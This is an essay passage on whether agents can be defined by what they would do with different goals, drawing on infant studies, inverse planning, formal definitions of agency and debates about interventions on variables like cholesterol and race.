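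It is harder to recognise that someone wants what you don't. Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik (1997) tested 159 children aged 14 and 18 months with crackers and raw broccoli. Most of the children preferred the crackers. An experimenter tasted both foods, and with some children she acted delighted by the broccoli and disgusted by the crackers. She then asked for some food. The 14-month-olds gave her what they liked themselves, whereas the 18-month-olds gave her what she had seemed to like, even when it was broccoli.

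Feiman and colleagues mention a related finding by Egyed, Király and Gergely (2013), in which 18-month-olds gave a person the object she had reacted to with pleasure. This fits the earlier result but is weaker evidence for it, because a child could succeed without preferring a different object. In the broccoli experiment, the children had to set their own preference aside. But they had just watched the experimenter enjoy the broccoli, so they only had to recognise what she actually wanted, not work out what she would have eaten if she had liked crackers.

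Children seem to manage questions of that kind much later. Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, reviews studies in which two events happen and either would have been enough to produce the outcome. By age six or seven, children correctly judge that the outcome would still have happened without one of the events. Earlier studies reported success in two-year-olds, but those children could have answered correctly without counterfactual reasoning.

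If infants understand agents before their first birthday but counterfactuals only years later, then understanding an agent can't depend on being able to ask what she would have done with another goal. But Gerstenberg points out that "what would have happened if" is difficult language for a child, so tests of counterfactual reasoning may miss an ability that is already there. Infants also may not understand agents in the full sense. Gergely and Csibra have themselves proposed that young infants may connect an action with its result and the obstacles in its way without attributing a wish to anyone. If so, the infant experiments provide less evidence about agent models than they first seem to, because an agent model includes beliefs as well as a goal.

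### Working backwards from a path

With adults, the evidence that observers consider other goals is much better. In 2009, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people infer goals by inverse planning. To plan is to start from a goal and work out what to do. An observer does the reverse, asking which goals would have made the observed actions a sensible plan. The rule is

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

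The last term is the prior, which is how probable the goal seemed before the person moved. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two terms on the right for each goal and then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

The rule needs a value for P(actions | goal), and people don't always take the best route. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments about social agents*, use a standard formula that allows for this:

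P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × Q)

Here Q measures how well the action serves the goal, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0, every action is equally likely, and as β grows, mistakes become rare.

Suppose Ana might want coffee, a book or a visit to her sister. The café is on the left, her sister lives further along in the same direction, and the bookshop is on the right. Before Ana leaves, an observer gives the three goals probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Let β be 1 and the better option at each point be worth 2 more than the worse one. Ana then takes the better option with probability e<sup>2</sup> / (e<sup>2</sup> + 1), or about 0.88, and the worse one with probability of about 0.12.

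Ana turns left, which suits both getting coffee and visiting her sister. The products are therefore 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 for coffee, 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.048 for a book and 0.1 × 0.88 = 0.088 for her sister. They add up to 0.576, so the probability of coffee is 0.44 / 0.576 = 0.76. She then walks past the café, and walking past suits only visiting her sister.

| Goal | Before she moves | After she turns left | After she passes the café |
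|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| A book | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Her sister | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.57 |

An observer's inference depends on which goals they have considered. Someone who didn't know about the sister would still be 90% sure that Ana wanted coffee when she walked past the café, because wanting a book wouldn't explain that any better. Someone who had considered only coffee would be certain she wanted it, whatever she did. The café owner can predict Ana's behaviour by assuming a single goal, but he can't use inverse planning to find out what she wants.

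Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested their proposal by showing adults an animated figure moving through simple mazes and asking where it was going. People's answers agreed well with the predictions of the models, one of which allowed the figure to change its goal on the way. This agreement is good evidence that adults compare several goals when they try to identify the real one. However, the possible destinations were marked on the screen, so participants didn't have to come up with them on their own.

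But these observers, like Davidson's interpreter, need only epistemic alternatives, which are goals the figure might actually have, for all the observers know. Even the model with changing goals is about which goals the figure actually had and when.

### What people change when they judge a cause

Causal judgments require observers to imagine something they know did not happen. Gerstenberg and colleagues developed the counterfactual simulation model to explain these judgments, starting with billiard balls. When ball A hits ball B and B rolls through a gate, people decide whether A caused this by imagining the scene without A and working out where B would have gone. The model runs this simulation many times, with small random changes to B's path because people can't be sure of it. If B misses the gate in three quarters of the simulations, the model assigns a 75% probability to A being the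 cause.

In one experiment, some people judged whether ball B would have missed without ball A, while others judged whether A caused B to go through. Across 18 animations, the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.96, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Eye movements suggest that people imagine what would have happened without A even when they aren't asked to. When people made causal judgments, about a quarter of their rapid eye movements went to places where B would have gone without A, compared with 8% when they judged only what had happened.

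*That was close!* (Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, 2022) applied the model to an agent. A player in a grid had ten steps to reach a star and could take a red path or a blue one, while doors opened and closed at random. Fifty adults predicted in advance whether the player would win on a given path. Another 50 saw the whole attempt and judged whether the player would have won on the other path. A third group of 50 judged whether the player had won or lost because of the chosen path.

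The causal judgments correlated strongly with the judgments made afterwards (0.96) but only weakly with the predictions made in advance (0.21). People who had seen the attempt knew when each door had opened, and they held those events fixed when they imagined the player taking the other path. This resembles Pearl's three-step procedure. However, a simple formula based on the outcome and the final positions of the doors predicted the causal judgments nearly as well (0.9), so the result doesn't prove that everyone ran a simulation.

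In this experiment, people changed the player's path, but the player wanted the star throughout. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* (Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, 2026), a red agent again tries to reach a star, while a blue agent who can move boxes either helps or gets in the way. The first experiment had 200 adults in four groups of 50. Each group judged either what blue intended, whether red would have succeeded without blue, how much effort blue made, or how responsible blue was.

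Ratings of responsibility depended on both what blue intended and how much difference blue made. Intention alone predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.90, and adding the counterfactual raised this to 0.93. People used blue's goal to interpret what blue did, but for the counterfactual they imagined the scene without blue. A second experiment with 150 adults, in which blue could mislead red by pretending to help, gave similar results.

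In a third experiment, with 100 adults, some participants saw red deal with the same blue agent twice, while others saw only the second attempt, in which red always failed. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw both attempts rated red's responsibility at 73 on average, compared with 44 for those who saw only the second. The researchers explained this by simulating whether red would have succeeded with different beliefs about blue. This counterfactual changes what red believes, but red still wants the star.

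Participants in these experiments never had to imagine that an agent had a different goal and judge what would have happened. The researchers clearly consider the question sensible. In their paper on social agents, Wu and colleagues write that "we can imagine and model how an agent would act" with a different goal or different abilities. Gerstenberg says that people could consider what would have happened if blue had had a different intention, and leaves it to future research to determine when such a contrast matters. The 2026 paper also cites work by Brockbank and colleagues (2024) on imagining people with different traits. This is closer, but people with different traits can have the same goal, since a cautious person and a reckless one may both want the star.

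Gerstenberg's explanation of why intentions matter also keeps the goal fixed. He argues that intending an outcome partly means you would have changed your actions to bring it about if circumstances had been different. If blue intends to help and someone blocks one route, blue will try another. Judging blue by this standard requires imagining different obstacles, but not a different intention.

A researcher could easily add the missing question to one of these grids by putting a second prize in the corner and asking where red would have gone if it had wanted that instead. Adults would probably find this simple, since inverse planning already requires them to work out which route suits each goal. Tracking their eyes would be more informative, because it could show whether they look towards the second prize without being asked, as they look towards the path a ball would have taken if it hadn't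 been knocked aside. But a positive result would show only how readily people think of other goals. Most adults could also say what the devout caretaker would do with her paraffin if she wanted the church to burn, without knowing whether anything could have made her want that.

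## Can an agent be defined by how it would behave if its goals were different?

Several computer scientists have tried to define agents precisely enough for a program to find them. Some of their definitions depend on what a system would do if things were different. Most of these involve different circumstances but the same goal, so they don't support the idea that an agent must be able to have other goals.

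*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit is an agent by this definition, because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

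### A mouse on the ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can step left or right, but the floor is icy, so it lands where it meant to with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise.

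If the mouse steps right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Stepping left gets it the cheese with probability 0.3, so it steps right. It would do better to step left if someone swapped the two probabilities for the cheese, or if the ice became so slippery that it landed where it meant to only a quarter of the time and so usually slipped to the right.

The model has ordinary variables for the mouse's move, position and utility. Kenton and colleagues give each one a mechanism variable, which stands for the rule that determines the variable's value. The mechanism for the move is the mouse's policy, the one for the position is how slippery the ice is, and the one for the utility is where the cheese tends to be.

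Causal models usually assume that changing one of these rules leaves the others as they were. Agents break this assumption, because moving the cheese changes the policy of a mouse that knows about it. Kenton and colleagues therefore draw a graph over the mechanism variables too. It has an arrow from one mechanism to another if changing the first changes the second while all the others stay fixed. Here, arrows run from the ice and the location of the cheese to the policy. Both concern what happens after the move, and they affect the policy because the mouse chooses its move for its consequences.

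To find out what the mouse cares about, an experimenter cuts some of the connections and lets the mouse learn about the cuts. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. Its utility has no further effects to cut, and the mouse's policy still responds to where the cheese is. If the mouse's steps no longer affect where it lands, it stops responding to the cheese as well, which means that it had been adapting its steps for the sake of their effects. When an arrow from one variable's mechanism to another's remains after the first variable's effects are cut, but disappears when the second variable's effects are cut, the procedure labels the first variable a utility and the second a decision.

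Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions, including that agents always choose the best policy available and that the experimenter can set each mechanism to any rule. When the assumptions fail, the labels can be wrong. For example, if a person and a robot share a single utility, the procedure labels them as one agent. The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If a utility is missing from the model, the procedure labels its direct causes as utilities instead.

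In the example, the experimenter changes the ice and the location of the cheese, but not the mouse's liking for cheese. The equations don't distinguish between moving the cheese and changing what the mouse wants, because the rule for the utility only specifies how often the mouse gets what it wants in each square. If the left-hand square becomes the good one nine times out of ten, the cheese may have moved, or it may have stayed put and the mouse may have started to want to avoid it. We could separate the two cases by giving the cheese's location its own variable. Changing the rule for the location would then move the cheese, while changing the rule for the utility would change what the mouse wants.

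A mouse that could never stop wanting cheese would still be an agent by this definition, as long as it adapted to the ice and to the location of the cheese. An experimenter could even identify its move as a decision without changing its utility, by leaving the utility out of the model and letting the procedure label the position and the location instead.

The thermostat with a dial is the opposite case, because its goal is easy to change. But if someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. They add that its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. They say much the same about AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a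 policy by trial and reward. The training process adapts to a change in what actions do, but the policy, once frozen, generally doesn't.

A thermostat isn't an agent, even though it could easily have a different goal. A mouse is an agent, but it may never be able to have any goal other than getting cheese.

### Before or after the plan

Whether the mouse adapts also depends on when the change happens. Suppose it faces the same puzzle hundreds of times. If someone moves the cheese for the whole series, the mouse learns this and changes its policy. If someone moves the cheese for a single trial after the mouse has finished learning, it steps right as usual and probably misses the cheese. Kenton and colleagues call the change to the series a pre-policy intervention and the change to the single trial a post-policy intervention. Their definition of an agent uses only pre-policy interventions.

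In *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) describe an AI that learns from the feedback of a second AI. If someone had altered the second AI to approve of everything, the learner's behaviour might depend on whether it knew about the alteration. How it would behave if it knew and how it would behave if it didn't are therefore different counterfactual questions.

The same is true of goals. Suppose Ana sets her phone to direct her to the café before she leaves home, then follows the directions without thinking. If she had wanted a book when she set the phone, she would have chosen the bookshop and turned right. If she had begun to want a book only at her front door, with her mind on something else, she would still have turned left. What she would have done "if she had wanted a book" therefore depends on when she began to want it. The earlier model of Ana left out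 this difference because it made her direction depend directly on her goal.

A goal-resampling counterfactual therefore has to specify when the goal is randomly redrawn. The timing may not matter for someone who keeps checking what she wants, but people often act out of habit or on plans they made earlier. Redrawing Ana's goal before she plans tests how well she plans for different goals, while redrawing it afterwards tests how much of her plan was still open to revision.

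### Goals and reflexes

Another approach is to find the kind of explanation that best fits what a system actually does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares explaining the system as a device, which reacts to its inputs according to a fixed table, with explaining it as an agent, which does whatever serves some goal.

They tested this with a yellow triangle moving around a maze that contained four coloured balloons. A device's next move depended only on what was in front of it and which way it had last moved. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, and so more than 100 trillion possible tables. The agents had only four possible goals, one for each balloon, and they took the best route with occasional mistakes. Orseau and colleagues gave "device" and "agent" a probability of one half each to begin with, and then applied Bayes' rule:

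P(agent | path) = M<sub>g</sub> / (M<sub>g</sub> + M<sub>d</sub>)

Here M<sub>g</sub> is the average probability of the path across the four goals, and M<sub>d</sub> is its average probability across the devices. Some table will fit almost any short path, but because M<sub>d</sub> is an average in which each table has a tiny share, a good fit by a few tables raises it only slightly.

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation made its path about 940 times more probable than the device explanation did. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation fit much better. The triangle could still count as an agent even if it was fairly bad at reaching its goal. It took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon by a route that needed only 36, and the agent explanation still fit better because the balloon was so hard to reach by accident.

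On another path, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned back for the green one. When Orseau and colleagues assumed it had a single goal, treating it as a device explained the path better than treating it as an agent. Once they allowed its goal to change, the agent explanation fit the path far better.

Even here, as in the maze experiments with adults, the possible goals are only epistemic alternatives. A triangle that could never have wanted anything but magenta would get the same score as one that could have, if both took the same path.

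Kenton and colleagues object that a method like this considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. They also point out that when a system makes only one choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is already too short for a goal to shorten it. The two approaches also disagree about real systems. AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go at a high level, included a network that picked a move from the position on the board without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues consider this network a good candidate for an agent, because "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of the network's weights. Kenton and colleagues would generally deny that the network is an agent by itself, because once its training is over, it won't adapt if its moves start to have different effects.

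MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. They consider how well we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal, and how much better this is than guessing at random. For a single decision between n options, the score is the largest value, over all settings of β, of

average of [log P<sub>β</sub>(action) − log(1/n)]

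P<sub>β</sub> is essentially the formula that inverse planning uses, with β again standing for reliability. For example, a mouse might see whether the cheese is on its left or its right and go towards it 80% of the time. The best available prediction gives an average log probability of −0.50, and guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19 for the goal of getting the cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. No system can score above 0 for a goal it cannot affect.

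When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a family of possible goals for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. Like the four balloons, the goals in this family are candidates for what the system is pursuing now.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because β can be negative, and the formula then predicts that the agent will pick the worse option. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and mention that they could have given such a mouse a negative score. They left the sign out for simplicity, and say that the score fits the idea of measuring how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. So we can't tell from the score whether the mouse is good at avoiding cheese or extremely bad at getting it.

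All these methods depend partly on the observer. Kenton and colleagues' labels depend on the choice of variables, and Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective because it depends on what the observer already knows. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a more recent paper, makes a stronger claim in its title. If that claim is right, no formula of this kind can identify a system's goal independently of the observer.

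### Agents that can take on many goals

The theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) is about agents that actually have to pursue different goals. An agent's regret is how far it falls short of the best possible performance. According to the theorem, an agent that keeps its regret low across a sufficiently diverse set of simple tasks must have learned an accurate model of how its environment behaves.

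They contrast this with inverse planning, in which we work out the goal from a policy and a model of the world. In the theorem, we work out the agent's model of the world from the policy and the goal.

The mouse example shows roughly why this is possible. If we tell a competent mouse to get to the right-hand square and it steps left, it must expect to slip more often than not. If we then let it choose between that task and others whose odds we know, its choices narrow down how slippery it thinks the ice is. With enough different tasks, we could work out everything it expects its actions to do.

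Carey and colleagues describe an earlier theorem that keeps the goal fixed and changes the world instead. If an agent adapts perfectly to a wide enough range of changes in its environment, we can recover a causal model of that environment from its behavior. Changing the goal and changing the world can therefore reveal similar things about what an agent knows. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the newer theorem to settings with hidden information and randomness.

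The theorem applies to agents that are competent at many goals, but it doesn't imply that every agent is. For example, it doesn't cover a mouse that cares only about cheese. The agents in the theorem also may not change their goals in the relevant sense. If Ana's employer sends her for coffee on Monday and for a book on Tuesday, her errand changes, but she may run both errands because she wants to keep her job.

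### The same behaviour from opposite goals

An observer who wants to swap Ana's goal for another must first separate her goal from her way of pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the observer can't do this from her behaviour alone.

They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R scores each thing the person might do in each situation. The planner p turns any reward function into a policy, and it includes all the person's skill, laziness and bias. If the person's policy is π, the observer looks for a pair with p(R) = π. But every reward function has a planner that makes this equation true, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π.

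Another pair is more troublesome. For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p, which does with each reward function what p would do with its negative:

−p(R) = p(−R)

It follows that −p(−R) = p(R). If p is a perfect maximiser, −p is a perfect minimiser, and someone who maximises R behaves exactly like someone who minimises −R in every situation. We therefore can't tell them apart by watching them for longer or by rearranging the world. If the café moved across the road, both would follow it. Kenton and colleagues' procedure can't distinguish them either, because it assumes that agents maximise.

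If both receive a new reward function, R′, the maximiser produces p(R′), the best policy for R′, while the minimiser produces p(−R′), the worst.

The place Ana wants to go scores 1, and the other place scores 0. The table shows three accounts of her that fit her left turn equally well.

| How Ana chooses | Goal that fits her left turn | If we set her goal to coffee | If we set her goal to a book |
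|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the option with the highest score | Coffee | Left | Right |
| She takes the option with the lowest score | A book | Right | Left |
| She turns left whatever the scores | Either | Left | Left |

If we redraw Ana's goal from a reference distribution that gives coffee a probability of 0.9, she turns left on 90% of mornings in the top row, 10% in the middle row and all of them in the bottom row. Resampling the goal leaves the rest of the model, here the planner, unchanged, but we can't tell from Ana's behaviour which planner she has.

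In the earlier school-run example, an experiment could have exposed the observer's mistake. This problem is harder because he would have to know which part of Ana to change before he could run an experiment.

The middle row looks absurd, but we can't reject it for being too complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't solve the problem. They measure how complicated something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two minus signs, so the programs for the two pairs are about equally long.

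The planner that ignores its reward function is nearly as simple as an explanation of Ana's behaviour can be. Any pair that fits her behaviour contains enough information to generate her policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself, and this planner is just the policy with a few extra symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account of a human being has to be longer, because it must separate what people want from their mistakes and say how large each mistake is. In one experiment they mention, the amount people would pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. These comparisons of length also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible account is a single character.

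### Ruling out the wrong planner

People routinely work out what others want, and they often agree about it. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how rational they are. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone. We have already seen several. Davidson's interpreter assumes that a speaker is mostly right, Dennett assumes by default that a creature wants what it ought to want, and inverse planning assumes β is positive.

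If we assume that people usually choose what serves their goals, we can dismiss both the Ana who minimises and the Ana who turns left regardless. A harder case is one where Ana tells her sister every morning that she is going to the bookshop, but always ends up in the café. She may want coffee and be embarrassed about it, or she may want a book and be unable to resist the smell of coffee. Both accounts make her a fairly normal person, but they lead to different predictions about what would happen if she had a letter to post and the postbox was on the right. The Ana who wants coffee would post her letter, but the Ana who can't resist the smell might end up in the café without posting it.

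Inverse planning treats mistakes as random noise, so if Ana makes the same mistake every day, the observer will wrongly conclude that it is what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions and enough data will make it possible to separate cases like these. If so, the claim about what Ana would do with another goal will rest on those assumptions as well as on her behaviour.

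Someone might also reply that the minimiser misuses the word "goal". If a person reliably acts to avoid books and get coffee, then coffee is her goal, whatever happens inside her head. This seems right, and it removes the middle row of the table. But it settles only what to call her present goal. If the process in her head picks the option with the lowest score, then to make her want a book we would have to give coffee the high score. A surgeon who didn't know this might give the book the high score, and she would turn left, contrary to what the surgeon expected.

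That suggests looking inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds a pair of tens, but he has been betting as if he does. Alice has to call or fold, and she calls. Her choice fits two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will.

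Now suppose we can read the program Alice is running. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. It seems clear that the first Alice wants the money. We can also say what each would do with a different goal. If we set the goal to money, the Alice who studies the cards still calls, while the Alice who studies Bob now folds.

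With a human player, we would normally watch a few more hands, especially one in which Alice knew what Bob was holding. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting those hands would also require normative assumptions. Even the program is easy to read only because its variables have names like "Bob's behaviour" and "chance of winning", and we trust those names. A brain has no such labels, so a neuroscientist who wanted to change Ana's goal would first have to work out which of her brain states represented coffee, and whether the rest of her brain was directed at getting it.

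## How natural are the interventions that causal models already use?

Causal models contain many variables that nobody knows how to set directly, just as a neuroscientist may not know how to make Ana want a book. Doctors, for example, talk about the effects of blood pressure, and sociologists about the effects of race. Some of these variables are much harder to change in isolation than others, so whether changing a goal is "no less natural" depends on what we compare it with.

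### What a clean change requires

Suppose a friend phones Ana and praises a new novel so warmly that Ana wants a book. We would like to use the call to find out whether her goal affects which way she turns. Let I be the phone call, X her goal and Y her direction. James Woodward's conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* presents them, are roughly these:

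- M1: I is the only cause of X. This morning the weather and Ana's mood make no difference to what she wants.
- M2: I doesn't cause Y by a route that bypasses X. The call fails this condition if the friend also mentions that the pavement on the left is flooded.
- M3: Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X. The call fails this one if the friend phones only on wet days, when Ana avoids the left-hand pavement anyway.
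- M4: I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, including the positions of the shops.

Free choice isn't enough to meet these conditions. An experimenter could choose to set a barometer's needle by hand to match the air pressure. The readings would still correlate with storms, even though the needle doesn't cause them.

The conditions always concern a particular effect, so whether a change of goal is surgical depends on which effect we are studying. In the first model of Ana, the weather affects her direction only through her goal, but it affects her coat directly. A warm spell therefore satisfies M2 if we are studying which way she turns, but not if we are studying what she wears.

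A drug trial is the easy case. A coin toss that shares no causes with recovery decides who gets the drug, so the doctor's preferences and the severity of the illness no longer influence the choice. Patients may feel better just because someone has given them a pill, which would break M2, but researchers can deal with this by giving the other patients a dummy pill. Trials also have an advantage not covered by the conditions, which is that two patients who swallow 20 milligrams of the same drug have had very nearly the same treatment, whereas two people with the same cholesterol level may have much less in common.

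### Must anyone be able to make the change?

The statistician Paul Holland, in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), held that only something that could in principle be a treatment in an experiment can be a cause. Greiner, in *Causation and Manipulation*, recalls the motto that Holland and his colleague Donald Rubin made up for this view, "no causation without manipulation". Holland allows experiments that would be unethical or impossible in practice.

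Holland compares three explanations of why a student did well in an exam. The first is that her teacher coached her, and we can compare this with what would have happened without the coaching. The second is that she is a woman. Holland thinks this can mean only that women tend to do better than men, because being a woman is an attribute and, he argues, a student whose attributes changed would no longer be the same unit. He calls the third explanation, that she studied, "problematical". We could perhaps stop her from studying, but then we would be imposing something on her, as the teacher did, whereas the explanation was about something she chose to do.

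Goals seem at least as problematic, since a goal is part of why someone chooses to study. When Ana is talked into wanting a book, Holland could say that the friend's talk is the treatment.

Holland's discussion of smoking suggests a more lenient test. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher argued that smoking might only be a sign of genetic differences that could be related to lung cancer. A critic replied that cancer rates rose with the amount people smoked and were lower among those who had stopped. Holland takes these points to emphasise the causal side of smoking, because people can smoke more or less and can give it up. So even smoking, which made the second step of the argument look like ordinary science, once needed this kind of defence. A wish for coffee passes the same test, since people want it more or less strongly and then stop wanting it, but a lifelong faith might not.

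Pearl rejects the restriction altogether. In *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (Pearl, 2019), he argues that researchers can apply the do-operator to any variable in a model, and that their ability to manipulate it matters only when they design an experiment. The result is still informative about actions people can take. If smoking had no effect on cancer, we could conclude that raising cigarette taxes wouldn't reduce cancer by making people smoke less, even if nobody could control smoking directly.

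A causal model lets us replace any equation, whether the change is sensible or absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a variable whose values are lizard, kitten and raven. We can write an equation that makes an animal's blood warm or cold depending on this variable, and then set a kitten's value to "lizard". We can calculate whether its blood would be warm or cold, but we have no idea what it would be for this kitten to become a lizard.

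Anything that moved the moon, such as another massive body, might also disturb the tides directly, so perhaps no physical process could meet Woodward's conditions for an intervention on the moon's pull. He accepts the intervention anyway, because we can use Newton's theory to work out what the tides would do if only that pull changed. On his view, an intervention needn't be physically possible, but we need a coherent description of it and good grounds for saying what would follow.

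Changing Ana's wish for a book is a fairly natural intervention. We have an agent model that predicts what she would do if she wanted something else, and people's errands, unlike the moon, change every day. In a model, we can just as easily set the devout caretaker's goal to ruining her church, but we have much weaker grounds for predicting what she would then do.

### The same total from different mixtures

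Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, discuss a problem that can arise even when we know how to change a variable. In their invented example, researchers measure only total cholesterol, which is the sum of HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which causes it.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
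| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Setting someone's total cholesterol to medium makes their probability of heart disease 0.1 if we give them high HDL and low LDL, or 0.8 if we give them low HDL and high LDL. Population records wouldn't help much. HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL, independently, in 40%, so the rate among people with a medium total is (0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8) / 0.44, or about 61%, which is the wrong prediction for either way of changing the total.

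A randomised trial could mislead us too. If the trial drug raised HDL and lowered LDL, researchers would find a rate of 10%, but they could not tell from their results that another drug could produce the same total cholesterol and a rate of 80%.

The ambiguity doesn't always matter. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol and is 0.3 for anyone whose total is medium, so Spirtes and Scheines call the effect on heart disease determinate. But in both versions HDL also affects another disease, whose probability is 0.2 when HDL is low and 0.9 when it is high. The same change in total cholesterol can therefore have a determinate effect on one disease and an ambiguous effect on another.

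The same is true of "wants a book." Ana might want something to read, or she might want a present for her nephew. Suppose the library is on the right, beyond the bookshop, and a toyshop is on the left.

| Why Ana wants a book | Bookshop open | Bookshop closed, and she knows it |
|---|---|---|
| To read | Right | Right, to the library |
| As a present | Right | Left, to the toyshop |

Setting her goal to a book has a definite effect on her direction while the bookshop is open, but not when it is closed. We could avoid the problem by replacing "wants a book" with the two more specific wishes, just as a cardiologist would replace total cholesterol with HDL and LDL. A wish for something to read could in turn be a wish to pass the time or to impress someone on the train, but we need to divide goals only until the remaining differences don't affect the behaviour we are interested in.

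A reference distribution that gives "a book" a probability of 0.5 leaves the same gap. If a quarter of its book wishes are for presents, then setting her goal to a book on a day when the shop is closed makes her go left with probability 0.25. But someone has to specify that fraction, which is easy to overlook because the original description, "wants a book", seemed complete.

### How someone came to be obese

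Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, raise a similar doubt about real studies. Researchers often estimate the effect of obesity on mortality by comparing people with different body mass indexes, which relate weight to height. Hernán and Taubman object that these studies don't specify how anyone's index would change. The method could affect a person's risk of death even when the resulting index is the same. For instance, someone who loses weight by exercising may live longer than if they had lost it by dieting.

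Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that this confuses the effect of obesity with the effects of what we do about it. He imagines "Lady Nature" altering the fat content of a muscle by one per cent and leaving everything else alone, including the processes that respond to fat. The do-operator describes her experiment. We can also ask about the effect of changing obesity by a particular method, such as a diet, but that is a separate question.

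His best example is the air in a tyre. Nobody can change its pressure without changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of air, and each of these may have effects of its own. We still say that tyre pressure affects how bumpy the ride is. Doctors likewise measure blood pressure because they think it matters, although its effects would be undefined by Hernán and Taubman's standard.

Pearl is right that a state's effect is still meaningful when the method of producing the state has side effects. If the friend's phone call makes Ana want a book and also puts her in a good mood, the good mood makes it harder to use the call as evidence, but it doesn't undermine the claim that wanting a book would make her turn right.

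The cholesterol example raises a different problem, because the state itself can take different forms. Even if Lady Nature set total cholesterol to medium with perfect precision, she would still have to choose a mixture. Pearl partly allows for this. He says that body mass index is only a coarse measure of obesity, that a full description would include many factors, and that he assumes we can model their joint effect. That assumption gives him a good answer to Hernán and Taubman, but whether a single number can replace the full description depends on what we want to predict.

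A commenter on *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* contrasts turning the knob on a power supply with setting the voltage to 10 volts. Anyone can follow the first instruction, but to follow the second we have to work out how. "Make Ana want a book" is more like the second. Pearl has shown that such an instruction can still be meaningful, but we still have to check whether every way of wanting a book would lead her to do the same thing.

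### Race, and attributes that may not come apart

In 2019 the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann made a more radical objection to counterfactuals about race. Researchers who study discrimination often ask how an employer would have treated the same applicant if the applicant had differed only in race. She argues that this treats race like a pill that we could give to one of two otherwise identical people. In her view, part of what makes someone Black in the United States is a history, a place in social institutions and the meanings that other people attach to the category. If we hold all of this fixed, we may have little left to change except skin colour, which isn't what we meant by race.

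One reply is to change what employers perceive, such as the name on a résumé, instead of an applicant's race. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with typically White names got about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Greiner and Rubin later defended this shift from race to perceived race in general terms. In 2016, Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed treating race as a bundle of parts, such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which can change separately.

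Kohler-Hausmann's objection also applies to the résumés, since an employer can infer something about race from a name only because of what the category already means in that society. The experiment still shows that the names made a difference, but the researchers need a view about what race is to call that difference an effect of race.

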